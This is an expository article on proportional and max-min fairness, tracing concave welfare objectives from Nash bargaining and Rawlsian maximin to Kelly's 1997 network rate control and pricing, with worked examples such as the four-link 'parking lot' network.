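# Proportional fairness and max-min fairness: concave objectives over average utilities, from network rate control to games

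## Allocations, utilities and concave objectives

Proportional fairness and max-min fairness are two rules for dividing something scarce among several parties, such as bandwidth among data flows or turns on a shared machine among its users. Both choose the allocation that maximises an objective, which is a number computed from what every party gets. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' shares. Equivalently, it chooses the allocation from which any feasible change would make the percentage changes in the shares add up to zero or less. Max-min fairness maximises the smallest share, and selects the allocation in which nobody can gain without reducing the share of someone who has as little or less.

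The rules differ on when one party's gain justifies another's loss. Under a rule that maximizes the total, any gain justifies any smaller loss. Under max-min fairness, no gain, however large, justifies a loss to someone already worse off than the gainer. Proportional fairness compares percentage changes, so a 50 per cent gain for one party outweighs a 20 per cent loss for another, whatever the absolute amounts.

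Versions of both rules existed in bargaining theory and moral philosophy before engineers used them. Engineers took up max-min fairness first. Massoulié and Roberts (2000) recount in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* that it was already the classical principle for sharing data networks when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly questioned it in the late 1990s and introduced proportional fairness as an alternative. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) analysed simple schemes for raising and lowering data rates and showed that the rates settle around a proportionally fair point. Researchers then applied the objectives to schedulers that serve users over time, strategic users, repeated games and, most recently, learning agents.

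### Four links in a row

A party's utility is a number that measures how much the party gets from an allocation. In the network papers, utility is often a function of the party's data rate, and for the moment we can treat it as the rate itself. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the available resources allow.

Take four links in a row, each with a capacity of 10. One long flow crosses all four links, and each link also carries one short flow that uses no other link. Call the long flow's rate x₀ and the short flows' rates x₁ to x₄. The feasible set is then every list of five non-negative rates for which

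x₀ + xᵢ ≤ 10 on each link i.

Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, calls this layout the "parking lot". It is about the smallest network in which one user's interests conflict with those of several others at once.

Some feasible allocations waste capacity. If every flow gets 3, each link has 4 units idle and every flow could get more. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no party can gain without another losing. In the parking lot, this means that every link is full, so each short flow gets exactly 10 − x₀. Every value of x₀ from 0 to 10 gives a Pareto efficient allocation. For example, the long flow can get 0 and the short flows 10 each, every flow can get 5, or the long flow can get 10 and the short flows 0. Choosing among these allocations requires a further principle.

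The obvious further principle is to carry as much traffic as possible. With every link full, total throughput is

x₀ + 4(10 − x₀) = 40 − 3x₀,

which is largest when x₀ = 0. The long flow gets 0, each short flow gets 10, and the total is 40. Equal rates of 5 would yield only 25. The arithmetic is simple: a unit of rate for the long flow uses up a unit on all four links, and so costs the short flows four units between them. Massoulié and Roberts work out the total for a row of any length. With L links of capacity 1 it is L − (L − 1) times the long flow's rate, so the longer the row, the more throughput the long flow costs. Nor does the result depend on the links being in a neat row with one short flow each. Le Boudec gets the same zero on a network of two links where one of them carries nine short flows.

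Maximizing the plain sum gives the long flow nothing, which Le Boudec describes as "gross unfairness". The long flow does use four times the resources per unit, so its user may have a weaker claim to each unit. If users could pay one another, the short flows' owners might even buy out the long flow and leave everyone content. But the network makes no such payments, and the objection is that the long flow gets nothing, not just that it gets less than the others. The plain sum counts a unit that lifts a user from 0 to 1 the same as a unit that lifts a user from 9 to 10, while many people's sense of fairness starts from the idea that these are different.

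Maximizing the plain sum can also leave the allocation undetermined. If two flows share a single link of capacity 10, every split that fills the link has a total of 10, including the split that gives one flow everything.

### What concavity does

The usual remedy is to let each further unit count for less, the more its recipient already has. Concave functions have this property. A function f is concave if, for any two points x and y and any fraction θ between 0 and 1,

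f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≥ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y).

On the graph of a concave function, the straight line joining any two points of the curve never rises above the curve. For a smooth function of one variable, this means that the slope never increases. A function is strictly concave if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ and θ is neither 0 nor 1. Total throughput is linear, so it is concave but not strictly concave.

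The natural logarithm is the standard example. Its slope at x is 1/x, so the slope is 1 at a rate of 1 and 0.1 at a rate of 10. A small addition to the rate therefore counts ten times as much for a flow at 1 as for a flow at 10. The slope grows without limit near zero, so an allocation that maximises a sum of logarithms never leaves anyone with nothing, provided some feasible allocation gives everyone something. On the single link with two flows, an even split and a split of 9 and 1 both have a total rate of 10, but the even split has the higher sum of logarithms, ln 25 = 3.22 compared with ln 9 = 2.20.

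A strictly concave objective can have only one best allocation in a network like this. The feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. If two different allocations tied for the maximum, the allocation halfway between them would also be feasible, and by strict concavity it would score higher than both, which is a contradiction. Le Boudec uses this argument to show that the proportionally fair allocation is unique.

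Because ln 0 is minus infinity, many papers use ln(1 + x) instead of ln x, as Neely (2014) does in *Network Optimization* when he sets out the problem of maximising users' utilities on a network. In the parking lot, this objective still gives the long flow a positive rate. The allocation with the highest throughput gives the long flow 0 and each of the four short flows 10. Shifting one unit on every link to the long flow raises its term from ln 1 = 0 to ln 2 = 0.693. Each short flow drops from 10 to 9 and loses ln(11/10) = 0.095, or 0.381 for all four. The objective therefore rises, although total throughput falls from 40 to 37. The objective is highest when the long flow has 1.4 and each short flow has 8.6.

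Using ln(1 + x) for convenience also changes the standard of fairness somewhat. Neely also mentions a version with an adjustable constant, (1/b) ln(1 + bx), which is nearly a straight line when b is small. In the parking lot, for any b of 0.3 or less, the maximum is back at zero for the long flow. Concavity alone therefore doesn't guarantee any party a share. Whether a party gets one depends on how steeply the function climbs near zero compared with how steeply it climbs where the better-off parties are.

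The curve can be interpreted in two ways. Massoulié and Roberts describe the logarithm as each user's own utility, which has diminishing returns, so the tenth megabit is less useful than the first. On that reading, maximising the sum of logarithms still means maximising total benefit, and poorly served users get priority only because an extra unit of rate benefits them more. This is an empirical claim, and it can be false. Massoulié and Roberts confine their analysis to elastic traffic, such as file transfers, which can proceed at any speed. A voice call needs close to its full data rate, and at half that rate it may be worth much less than half as much. On the other reading, the rate (or some other measure) already measures how well off each party is, and the curve represents the allocator's view that gains to the worse-off matter more. No measurement of users could refute that view. Because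 the mathematics is identical in both cases, it is easy to switch between the two readings without noticing.

### Taking turns

Many goods cannot be divided. Suppose that in every round one such prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it, goes to either Ana or Ben. The only outcomes of a round are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no rule can treat the two alike within a round, though a rule can do so over many rounds. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) uses the two-round case to distinguish being free of envy overall from being free of envy in every round. If Ana and Ben win once each, neither prefers the other's total, but in each round the loser envies the winner.

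A party's time-average utility is its total utility so far divided by the number of rounds. If Ana wins a fraction p of the rounds, her average is p and Ben's is 1 − p. In the long run, the possible pairs of averages fill the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This feasible set is convex, even though the set for a single round, in which the prize cannot be divided, is not.

The result depends on whether the concave function is applied to the utilities in each round or to their time averages. With the function ln(1 + u), where u is utility, the winner of any round contributes ln 2 and the loser ln 1 = 0, so the sum is 0.693 whoever wins. The average of this sum over the rounds is also 0.693, whether the two alternate or Ana wins every time. If the function is applied to the time averages instead, the sum is 0.693 when Ana always wins, 0.783 when she wins three rounds in four, and 2 ln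 1.5 = 0.811, its maximum, when the two take equal turns. The same distinction matters for the minimum, because the smaller utility is 0 in every round, but the smaller time average is 0.5 under equal turns.

The general fact behind these numbers is Jensen's inequality. For a concave function φ and the lists of utilities u(1), …, u(T) from T rounds,

φ( [u(1) + … + u(T)] / T ) ≥ [ φ(u(1)) + … + φ(u(T)) ] / T.

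This inequality extends the definition of concavity from two points to many, and the proof in Neely's notes merges points two at a time. The two sides are equal when every round has the same utilities, or when φ is a straight line. Otherwise the left side can be larger, and the difference measures how much the objective rewards evening out utilities across rounds. A concave function of average utilities therefore rewards taking turns, which an average of concave functions need not do.

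In the example so far, the round-by-round objective gives the same score whoever wins the prize. If the prize is instead worth 1.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben, each round scores ln 2.1 = 0.742 if Ana wins and ln 2 = 0.693 if Ben does. This ten per cent difference in value is enough for round-by-round maximisation to give Ana every prize. Maximising the objective over time averages gives Ana about 55 per cent of the rounds and Ben the rest, with a score of 0.845. The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm is applied to each round's utilities or to their time averages.

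Judging each round separately can also waste value. Igarashi and colleagues give an example with two people and two items over four rounds. Ana values the items at 4 and 5, and Ben values them at 3 and 9. If Ana takes both items in two of the rounds and Ben takes both in the other two, each round is Pareto efficient, since any change would take something from the person who has everything. The totals are 18 for Ana and 24 for Ben. Yet both would be better off, with totals of 21 and 27, if Ana took the first item every time and the second item once, while Ben took the second item in the other three rounds.

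For these reasons, work on repeated decisions mostly applies the concave function after averaging. Neely (2013), in *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games*, gives the general form, which is to maximise a concave "fairness function" of the players' time-average utilities. His two examples are the sum of the logarithms of these averages and the minimum of the averages, up to a cap.

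When rounds differ in length, the option that earns more per hour can lower overall earnings per hour. For example, a machine might alternate between two kinds of job. The first takes one hour and earns 10, and the second can be done in one hour for 1 or in ten hours for 11. The longer option earns 1.1 per hour rather than 1, but choosing it lowers the machine's overall earnings from 5.5 to 1.9 per hour because it delays the jobs that earn 10. Neely (2026), in *Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems*, studies this setting and notes that picking the best-looking option for each task is generally suboptimal, even with a single kind of reward and a linear objective. Jensen's inequality still holds in such a system if each task is weighted by its duration.

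Time averages ignore the order of turns. Ana and Ben average one half each whether they strictly alternate or Ana wins the first thousand rounds and Ben the next thousand, although in the second case Ben waits a thousand rounds for his first win. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), groups of two to ten agents competed repeatedly for a single prize, with each agent learning by trial and error. In groups of three or more, a conventional measure of how evenly the agents shared the total reward was above 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the same agents did 7 to 35 per cent worse than agents that moved at random on a measure of how well they alternated. A fairness function of long-run averages would also miss this poor alternation. Someone who cares about waiting times has to average over shorter stretches or add a separate term for regularity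 to the objective.

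## 1950 to 1987: the product rule and the worst-off rule before Kelly

The logarithm is one of many concave functions that reward even sharing. The best-known argument for choosing it comes from bargaining theory, where the mathematician John Nash derived an equivalent rule in 1950 without assuming anything about logarithms or fairness over time. The rule of favouring the worst-off has a separate history, mostly in moral philosophy, and network engineers were using a version of it by the 1980s.

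### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways and get a known outcome if they fail to agree. He measured these gains by each person's preferences over gambles. If Ana is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and an even chance of a car or nothing, and getting nothing has zero utility, then the bicycle has half the utility of the car.

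If a function u describes Ana's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Her utility scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. Nash placed the zero at the outcome without cooperation. He left the units arbitrary, so a gain of 2 for Ana need not be the same benefit as a gain of 2 for Ben. He also let the two people agree to settle a matter by lottery, which makes the feasible set convex, just as taking turns does.

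Four conditions then determine the agreement:

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement gives both people more.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set stays the same when the two people swap places, both gain the same amount.
- Rescaling: a change in the unit of one person's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence: if the solution to a problem is still available after some other options disappear, it is still the solution.

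Nash listed only efficiency, independence and symmetry as assumptions about the solution. The rescaling condition was already part of his set-up, because the units of utility were arbitrary.

The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the agreement with the largest product u₁u₂, where each utility is a gain over the zero point. This product is the Nash welfare.

We can choose units so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). Then no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the line segment from (1, 1) to that point would also be feasible, by convexity, and a small step along it would change the utilities to 1 + a and 1 + b with a + b positive. For a small enough step, the product would exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). So the feasible set lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and it fits inside a large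 square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two people. If the square were the feasible set, its solution would be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. The real feasible set is a part of the square that contains (1, 1), so by independence its solution is also (1, 1).

This proof already shows the link to proportional fairness. Both gains are set to 1, so a change of 0.01 is a change of 1 per cent. No feasible point has a total above 2, so the percentage changes in any feasible move add up to at most zero. Because ln(u₁u₂) = ln u₁ + ln u₂ and the logarithm is increasing, the allocation with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. The same holds for any number of parties, as long as everyone's gain is positive.

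Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. Under the product rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, because Jack's gain would fall by 20 per cent while Bill's would rise by only 17 per cent.

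Critics have attacked independence more than Nash's other conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben can split one unit freely, and Nash's rule gives each of them half. A new regulation then forbids Ben from taking more than half. The even split is still available, so by independence it is still the solution, although Ben's best prospect has dropped from 1 to 0.5 while Ana's has not changed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the most that each could have got, so Ana would get two thirds and Ben one third. Nash's theorem therefore leaves room for other reasonable rules, but anyone who rejects the product must also reject one of his four conditions, and independence is the easiest to give up.

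The zero point also raises a moral difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units to divide, and without an agreement Ana would have 4 and Ben nothing. The product of their gains, (a − 4)(10 − a), is largest when Ana's share a is 7, which leaves Ben 3. This is a plausible forecast of what two skilled bargainers would settle on, but a much less attractive standard of fairness, since it gives Ana more only because she was better off to start with.

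Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used the product to rank a whole society's options. They measured utilities from a different zero, an "origin" that is one of the worst states for everybody. If having nothing is the origin for both Ana and Ben, the product rule gives each of them 5. The formula is the same as Nash's, but bargaining power no longer affects the result. Someone now has to decide what counts as one of the worst states, whereas Nash took his zero from what happens when talks fail.

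### Rawls, Harsanyi and Sen on the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls gave the worst-off rule its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under his difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle applies to a society's main institutions, such as its property law and its economy, and only after those institutions have secured equal basic liberties and fair opportunity for everyone. Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" rather than happiness. These are things people need whatever their plans in life, such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

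Primary goods make it easier to say who is worst off, but Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that someone still has to combine each person's different goods into one index, and that any such index imposes the same trade-offs on everyone. A person who takes a dangerous job for high pay may accept a trade-off between health and wealth quite different from the one in the index.

Rawls argued for his principles by asking what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. He suggested that they would have reason to choose as if by "maximin", the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city if getting there meant taking a plane,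 because the plane might crash. Harsanyi held that people who did not know their position should maximise expected utility instead. If they had an equal chance of being anyone, this would mean choosing the society with the highest average utility, which is a form of utilitarianism.

Rawls had already given part of his answer in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He called maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. One of his reasons was that people must be able to keep to the principles they agree on, and that it is harder for the worst-off to accept lower life prospects so that others can have more than it is for the better-off to accept somewhat less.

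This distinction answers the plane example, because a traveller who accepts a small risk for her own benefit is in a different position from a society that makes some people badly off for the benefit of others. But Harsanyi's second kind of example involves no gamble. A doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Priority for the worst-off seems to require giving the drug to the patient with cancer, who would benefit far less. Rawls replied to cases like this that his criterion is for the large-scale design of institutions, and that decisions by doctors or universities need other principles.

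That reply protects the difference principle but narrows its scope. Anyone who applies a worst-off rule to a small allocation problem, such as dividing the capacity of a data link, therefore needs an argument other than Rawls's.

A rule that compares only the minimum utilities also has a purely formal defect. It treats the allocations (1, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, even though the second gives one party eight more units at nobody's expense. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a lexicographic version, which Rawls adopted. It compares the worst-off in each allocation first, then, if they are tied, the second worst-off, and so on. Economists call this ordering leximin. It ranks (1, 9) above (1, 1) because the smallest utilities are equal and the next smallest is 9 rather than 1.

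Ties in the minimum utility can be common. In one of Moulin's examples, five colleagues choose one of six radio programmes for a shared office, and every programme leaves someone with a utility of 0, so the minimum cannot distinguish between them. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are (0, 1, 3, 6, 6) for one programme and (0, 1, 1, 6, 10) for another. Leximin selects the first because its third-lowest utility is 3 rather than 1, although its total is 16 and the other's is 18.

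Strictly speaking, leximin does not maximise any objective, because no formula can give each allocation a single score that reproduces the leximin ranking. Network researchers later found smooth concave objectives that approximate it as closely as desired.

### Max-min fairness in data networks

Network engineers needed a fair way to set the rates of flows that cross several links. Dividing each link equally among its flows could waste capacity, because a flow held back on one link cannot use its full share of another. Jeffrey Jaffe's *Bottleneck Flow Control* (1981) gave equal rates to all users held back by the same link. Dimitri Bertsekas and Robert Gallager's textbook *Data Networks* (1987) gave the definition of max-min fairness that later papers use, in which no flow's rate can rise without lowering the rate of another flow that has as little or less.

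When the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, as it is for rates on a network, there is exactly one max-min fair allocation, which is also the one leximin ranks first. Without convexity there may be none. If the only two options are (1, 2) and (2, 1), switching from either to the other helps the party with 1 and hurts only the party with 2, so neither is max-min fair. Leximin ranks the two equally. If the parties can alternate equally between the options, each averages 1.5, and that allocation is max-min fair.

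The definition of max-min fairness is hard to check directly because it refers to every feasible change, but checking for bottlenecks is easy. A link is a bottleneck for a flow if the link is full and no other flow on it has a higher rate. Le Boudec proves that an allocation is max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck.

Suppose first that every flow has a bottleneck. That link is full, and no other flow on it has a higher rate, so raising the flow's rate requires lowering the rate of another flow that has an equal or lower rate. The allocation is therefore max-min fair. Now suppose that some flow has no bottleneck. Then every full link on its path carries another flow with a higher rate. We can lower the rate of one such flow on each full link by a small amount and raise the original flow's rate by the same amount, since the other links on its path have spare capacity. This lowers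 only rates that were higher than the original flow's, so the allocation was not max-min fair.

The theorem also leads to a method called water-filling for finding the allocation. The method starts with every rate at zero and raises all the rates together. When a link becomes full, it freezes the flows that use that link and keeps raising the others, until every flow is frozen. The link that caused a flow to freeze is its bottleneck, since the link is full and every other flow on it froze at the same moment or earlier.

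In the parking lot with four links of capacity 10, all five rates rise together until they reach 5. Every link then carries 5 + 5 = 10 and is full, so the rates stop rising. This equal split gives a total of 25, against a possible 40. Max-min fairness does not weight flows by how many links they use.

Le Boudec's network of two links gives a less even result. Each link has a capacity of 10, and one long flow uses both. The first link also carries one short flow, and the second carries nine. When all the rates reach 1, the second link is full, so the long flow and the nine short flows stop rising. The remaining short flow rises to 9. Someone who cared only about the minimum could have left it at 1, with 8 units of the first link idle, which is the choice between (1, 1) and (1, 9) in a network. The loss of throughput is also much smaller here, since the max-min fair rates add up to 19 and the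 highest possible total is 20.

Networks can reach these rates without a central computer to calculate them. Each node can use fair queuing, which gives every waiting flow the same amount of service. Senders must also hold back new data until the network has delivered enough of the old. Le Boudec notes that some older proprietary networks, such as IBM's SNA, did roughly this with a fixed limit on undelivered data.

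Both parts are necessary. Suppose eleven flows share a link of 11 megabits per second, and fair queuing gives each of them 1. Ten of them then continue onto a link that can carry only 1 megabit per second, where nine tenths of their data is lost. The eleventh continues onto a link with room for 10. If the ten senders each slowed down to the 0.1 that gets through, the eleventh flow could have 10. If they keep sending at full speed, it stays at 1, even though every node treats every flow equally.

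### Which losses each rule accepts

The product rule and the worst-off rule can disagree about the same change in the parking lot network. If every flow starts at 5 and one unit on every link moves from the long flow to the short flow, the long flow loses 20 per cent and each of the four short flows gains 20 per cent. The percentage changes add up to +60 and the sum of logarithms rises, so the product rule favours the change. Max-min fairness rules it out, even with a thousand short flows, because the long flow would end up with 4, less than any flow has now.

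The product gives an exact rate of exchange for large changes, so doubling one party's utility makes up for halving another's. Small gains to many parties can also make up for a large loss to one. If a hundred parties each gain 1 per cent, the product rises by a factor of 2.7, which is enough to offset a 63 per cent loss to another party, even one who was already the worst off. The product rule never reduces anyone to zero, but this is little protection. Max-min fairness has the opposite fault, because it would let a hundred parties fall from 100 to 2 in order to raise the worst-off party from 1 to 1.1.

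Which of these is worse depends a good deal on what is being shared. Moulin considers people who share a radio and each like exactly one of five stations. Suppose there are 100 people, and the stations have 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 fans. Maximising the sum means playing the most popular station all the time. The worst-off rule gives each station a fifth of the time. The product rule gives each station time in proportion to its fans, so the most popular station gets 40 per cent and the three least popular get 10 per cent each.

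Moulin thinks the proportional split is the most sensible for musical taste. But if the five groups are in five sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nearly everyone would save the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum of utilities. He thinks equal time makes sense if the listeners are away from home and each station carries news from one group's home town, because the radio then meets a need.

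Moulin also considers five listeners and five stations. Two of the listeners each like only one station, which nobody else likes. The other three each like two of the remaining three stations, so each of those stations has two fans. The worst-off rule lets everyone hear a station they like two sevenths of the time, or about 29 per cent. The product rule plays all five stations equally, so the first two listeners hear a station they like 20 per cent of the time and the other three 40 per cent. Moulin thinks the flexibility of liking two stations deserves some reward. The first two listeners are in much the same position as the long flow in the parking lot, since an hour of a station they like benefits one person and an hour of any other station benefits two.

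### Units and zero points

The rules also need different information about utility. Here is how the choice made by each rule responds to changes in measurement:

| Rule | Changes that make no difference | Changes that can alter the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Moving each party's zero by its own amount | Multiplying one party's utilities by a constant |
| Product | Multiplying each party's utilities by its own positive constant | Moving one party's zero |
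| Leximin | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities | Rescaling one party's utilities, or moving one party's zero |

If we took Nash's figures for Bill and Jack's barter at face value and equalised the gains, each man would gain 6.75, with a lottery to decide who gets the knife. Multiplying all of Jack's figures by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but equal gains would then mean 16.4 for Bill and only 1.6 for Jack on Jack's original scale. The product rule recommends the same barter with either set of figures. Leximin makes sense only if there is some fact about whether Bill or Jack is better off. It doesn't depend on how much better off, so applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's scale leaves its ranking unchanged.

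The product rule's insensitivity to units is useful when people report their own utilities. Moulin shows that a person can gain by exaggerating the strength of a preference if the arbitrator maximises the sum, and by understating it if the arbitrator follows the worst-off rule. Neither tactic helps under the product rule. But reporting a higher zero point helps under both the product rule and the worst-off rule, so a party has reason to claim that it would do well without an agreement. In the 10-unit example, this claim gained Ana 2 extra units.

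Data rates avoid most of these problems because they have a natural zero and a common unit, and the network can measure them without asking users. They don't show whether 5 megabits per second is worth as much to one user as to another, but max-min fairness on rates in effect assumes that it is.

### When there are only harms to share

The work so far has been about sharing benefits. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) examine what happens to the product rule when a group must choose among options that all do harm, such as sites for a landfill or districts for a power cut. They allow lotteries over the options and measure each person's outcome by expected harm.

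With benefits, the product rule treats groups well in this setting. Suppose a group makes up a third of the population. If its members could choose any lottery, but it applied only a third of the time and they got nothing otherwise, no choice would make every member better off than under the product rule.

Neither maximising nor minimising the product works for costs. Maximising it would give burdens to the people who mind them most, and minimising it would favour any option that spares one person entirely, since a single zero makes the product zero. Cookson and colleagues therefore start from the percentage test with its direction reversed. An allocation x of costs passes if, for every alternative y, the average over all people of (cost under y) ÷ (cost under x) is at least 1.

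Some very unfair allocations pass this test. If two people have one chore to divide, an even split passes, but so does giving the whole chore to either person. The person with no chore has a burden of zero, so taking on any of it would raise their burden by an infinite percentage, and no reduction in the other person's burden could offset that.

An obvious fix is to require that everyone bear some cost. This works well for chores, and more generally whenever, for each person, some option puts a cost on that person alone. There is then always an allocation that passes the test and gives everyone a positive cost, and nobody bears more than 1/n of their own worst cost, where n is the number of people.

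Many public decisions have no options of this kind, so the repair can fail. Suppose one option places burdens of 1 and 2 on two people, and the other places burdens of 0 and 3 on them. The only allocation that passes the test is choosing the second option with certainty, which puts the whole burden on one person.

Even when a suitable allocation exists, it can be perverse. Suppose that one landfill site would harm nine residents equally and another would harm only a tenth resident. The only allocation that passes the test and gives everyone some risk of harm puts the landfill near the nine with a probability of 90 per cent. With 99 residents instead of nine, the probability would be 99 per cent. Cookson and colleagues observe that a united group becomes weaker as it grows, whereas the fans of a radio station become stronger.

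The worst-off rule works unchanged here, because minimising the largest cost is the same as maximising the smallest utility. It gives each site a probability of one half, however many people live near it. The product rule also gives a sensible answer if we move the zero point and measure each resident's utility as the harm avoided compared with that resident's worst option, so that everyone has something to gain. The product is then largest when the site near the nine has a probability of 10 per cent. Cookson and colleagues propose a rule, Flipped-MNW, that likewise converts the problem into one about benefits. It has better fairness guarantees across public decisions in general, but does worse than the reversed percentage test for chores.

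## 1997: Kelly defines proportional fairness for communication networks

Kelly came to proportional fairness from the practical question of how to charge for data networks and control their traffic. In December 1992, the National Science Foundation announced that it would soon stop paying for the main backbone of the US internet, and nobody was sure how commercial networks would set their prices. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1993) report in *Pricing the Internet* that a large university then typically paid a flat fee of $30,000 to $35,000 a year for a connection of 1.5 megabits per second, however much it sent. An extra packet costs almost nothing to carry when a network has spare capacity, but on a full network it delays or displaces somebody else's packet, and a flat fee gives the sender no reason to care. Traffic on the backbone was doubling every year, and in November 1992 some audio and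 video broadcasts caused severe delays.

Telephone calls had been easier to charge for, because an operator can charge by the minute and refuse new calls when the lines are full, whereas senders of elastic traffic usually take whatever rate the network allows. On the internet, senders adjusted their own rates when they noticed congestion. Telephone companies were developing a rival technology, ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), with a service for elastic traffic in which the network signaled how fast senders should transmit. Both kinds of network needed a principle for setting rates, and it wasn't obvious whether the rates should depend on what people paid.

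MacKie-Mason and Varian proposed a "smart market" in which every packet would carry a bid. The network would carry the packets with the highest bids and charge the same price for each, roughly the highest rejected bid. Shenker, Clark and colleagues found several problems with this in *Pricing in Computer Networks* (1996). A losing packet is usually sent again later, so its bid should reflect the cost of a delay of unknown length. A packet that crosses several links has to win at each of them, although its sender only cares whether it arrives. And a single packet from the middle of a file has no value on its own.

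Kelly instead put a price on a continuing flow over its whole route. Kelly (1997) suggested in *Tariffs and Traffic*, a talk from that June, that increasingly intelligent software acting for users would lessen the distinction between pricing and engineering.

### The SYSTEM problem

Kelly introduced proportional fairness in a short paper, *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic* (1997). It models a network as a set of resources, which we can think of as links, where link j has capacity Cⱼ. Each user sends data along a route, which is a set of links. Kelly also let users split traffic across several routes, but the formulas are simpler with one route per user.

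User r sends at rate xᵣ and gets utility Uᵣ(xᵣ), where Uᵣ is increasing, strictly concave and smooth. Different users can have quite different utility functions. We measure utility in money because users will compare it with payments. The difference Uᵣ(10) − Uᵣ(5) is therefore the most user r would pay per unit of time to raise their rate from 5 to 10.

Kelly called the overall problem SYSTEM:

maximise U₁(x₁) + U₂(x₂) + …

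subject to the traffic on each link j being at most Cⱼ, with no negative rates.

Yi and Chiang (2008), in *Stochastic network utility maximisation*, trace a field of research to this problem, which engineers now call network utility maximisation. The capacity limits are simple and the objective is concave, so a planner who knew all the utility functions could solve it by standard methods, but no operator knows them. Shenker and colleagues point out that a network handles packets without identifying the application they belong to, so it can't determine how much a delay matters to anyone.

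### Shadow prices

The way around this starts with prices. Suppose we drop the capacity limits and instead charge μⱼ for each unit of traffic on link j. The quantity to maximise, which mathematicians call the Lagrangian, becomes

Σ Uᵣ(xᵣ) + Σ μⱼ(Cⱼ − traffic on link j),

where the first sum is over users and the second over links. User r's rate enters this expression only through Uᵣ(xᵣ) − λᵣxᵣ, where λᵣ is the sum of the prices of the links on r's route. We can therefore choose each user's rate separately, even though users share links.

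The best rate is the one at which a further unit is worth exactly what it costs. The prices are right if the resulting traffic fits the network and no link with spare capacity charges anything. Together, the conditions are:

- Uᵣ′(xᵣ) = λᵣ for every user with a positive rate, and Uᵣ′(0) ≤ λᵣ for every user with a rate of zero.
- No link carries more than its capacity.
- No price is negative, and every link with spare capacity has a price of zero.

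Any rates that meet these conditions solve SYSTEM. To see this, take any other feasible list of rates y. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so switching from x to y changes user r's utility by at most Uᵣ′(xᵣ)(yᵣ − xᵣ), which is at most λᵣ(yᵣ − xᵣ). Adding this up over users and regrouping the terms by link, the total gain is at most

Σ μⱼ(traffic on link j under y − traffic on link j under x).

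Every link with a positive price is already full under x, so its traffic can't increase. Every other link has a price of zero. The sum is therefore at most zero, and y is no better than x. Conversely, suitable prices exist for any solution of SYSTEM, by a standard theorem.

If link j had a little more capacity, say δ, the same argument would limit the gain in total utility to μⱼδ, and for small δ the gain is very close to this limit. Economists call μⱼ the link's shadow price because it is the value of one more unit of capacity there, whether or not anyone pays it.

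### Dividing the work between users and network

The Lagrangian gives each user a separate problem. Kelly's USER problem is to choose the rate xᵣ that maximises Uᵣ(xᵣ) − λᵣxᵣ, given a price λᵣ per unit of rate. His first NETWORK problem is to choose feasible rates that maximise the operator's revenue, Σ λᵣxᵣ, at the same prices. Kelly proves in Theorem 1 that there are prices at which the rates users choose also maximise revenue, and that these rates solve SYSTEM.

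The second half of the theorem follows from two inequalities. If x solves every USER problem, no feasible y has a larger value of Σ Uᵣ(yᵣ) − Σ λᵣyᵣ than x does. If x also solves the NETWORK problem, no feasible y has a larger value of Σ λᵣyᵣ. Adding the inequalities cancels the prices, so no feasible y has a larger total utility than x. The λᵣ in the first half come from the shadow prices.

Theorem 1 removes the need for a planner who knows everyone's utility, but it gives the operator a poor way of choosing rates. In the parking lot, with its four links of capacity 10, suppose every user's utility is the logarithm of the rate. The right prices turn out to be 1/2 per unit for the long flow and 1/8 for each short flow. When every link is full, the revenue is

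x₀/2 + 4(10 − x₀)/8 = 5,

whatever the long flow's rate x₀. An operator who only looks at revenue has no reason to pick one value of x₀ over another. If the price to the long flow were slightly too high, revenue would be largest with the long flow at 10 and the short flows at 0, and if it were slightly too low, the other way round.

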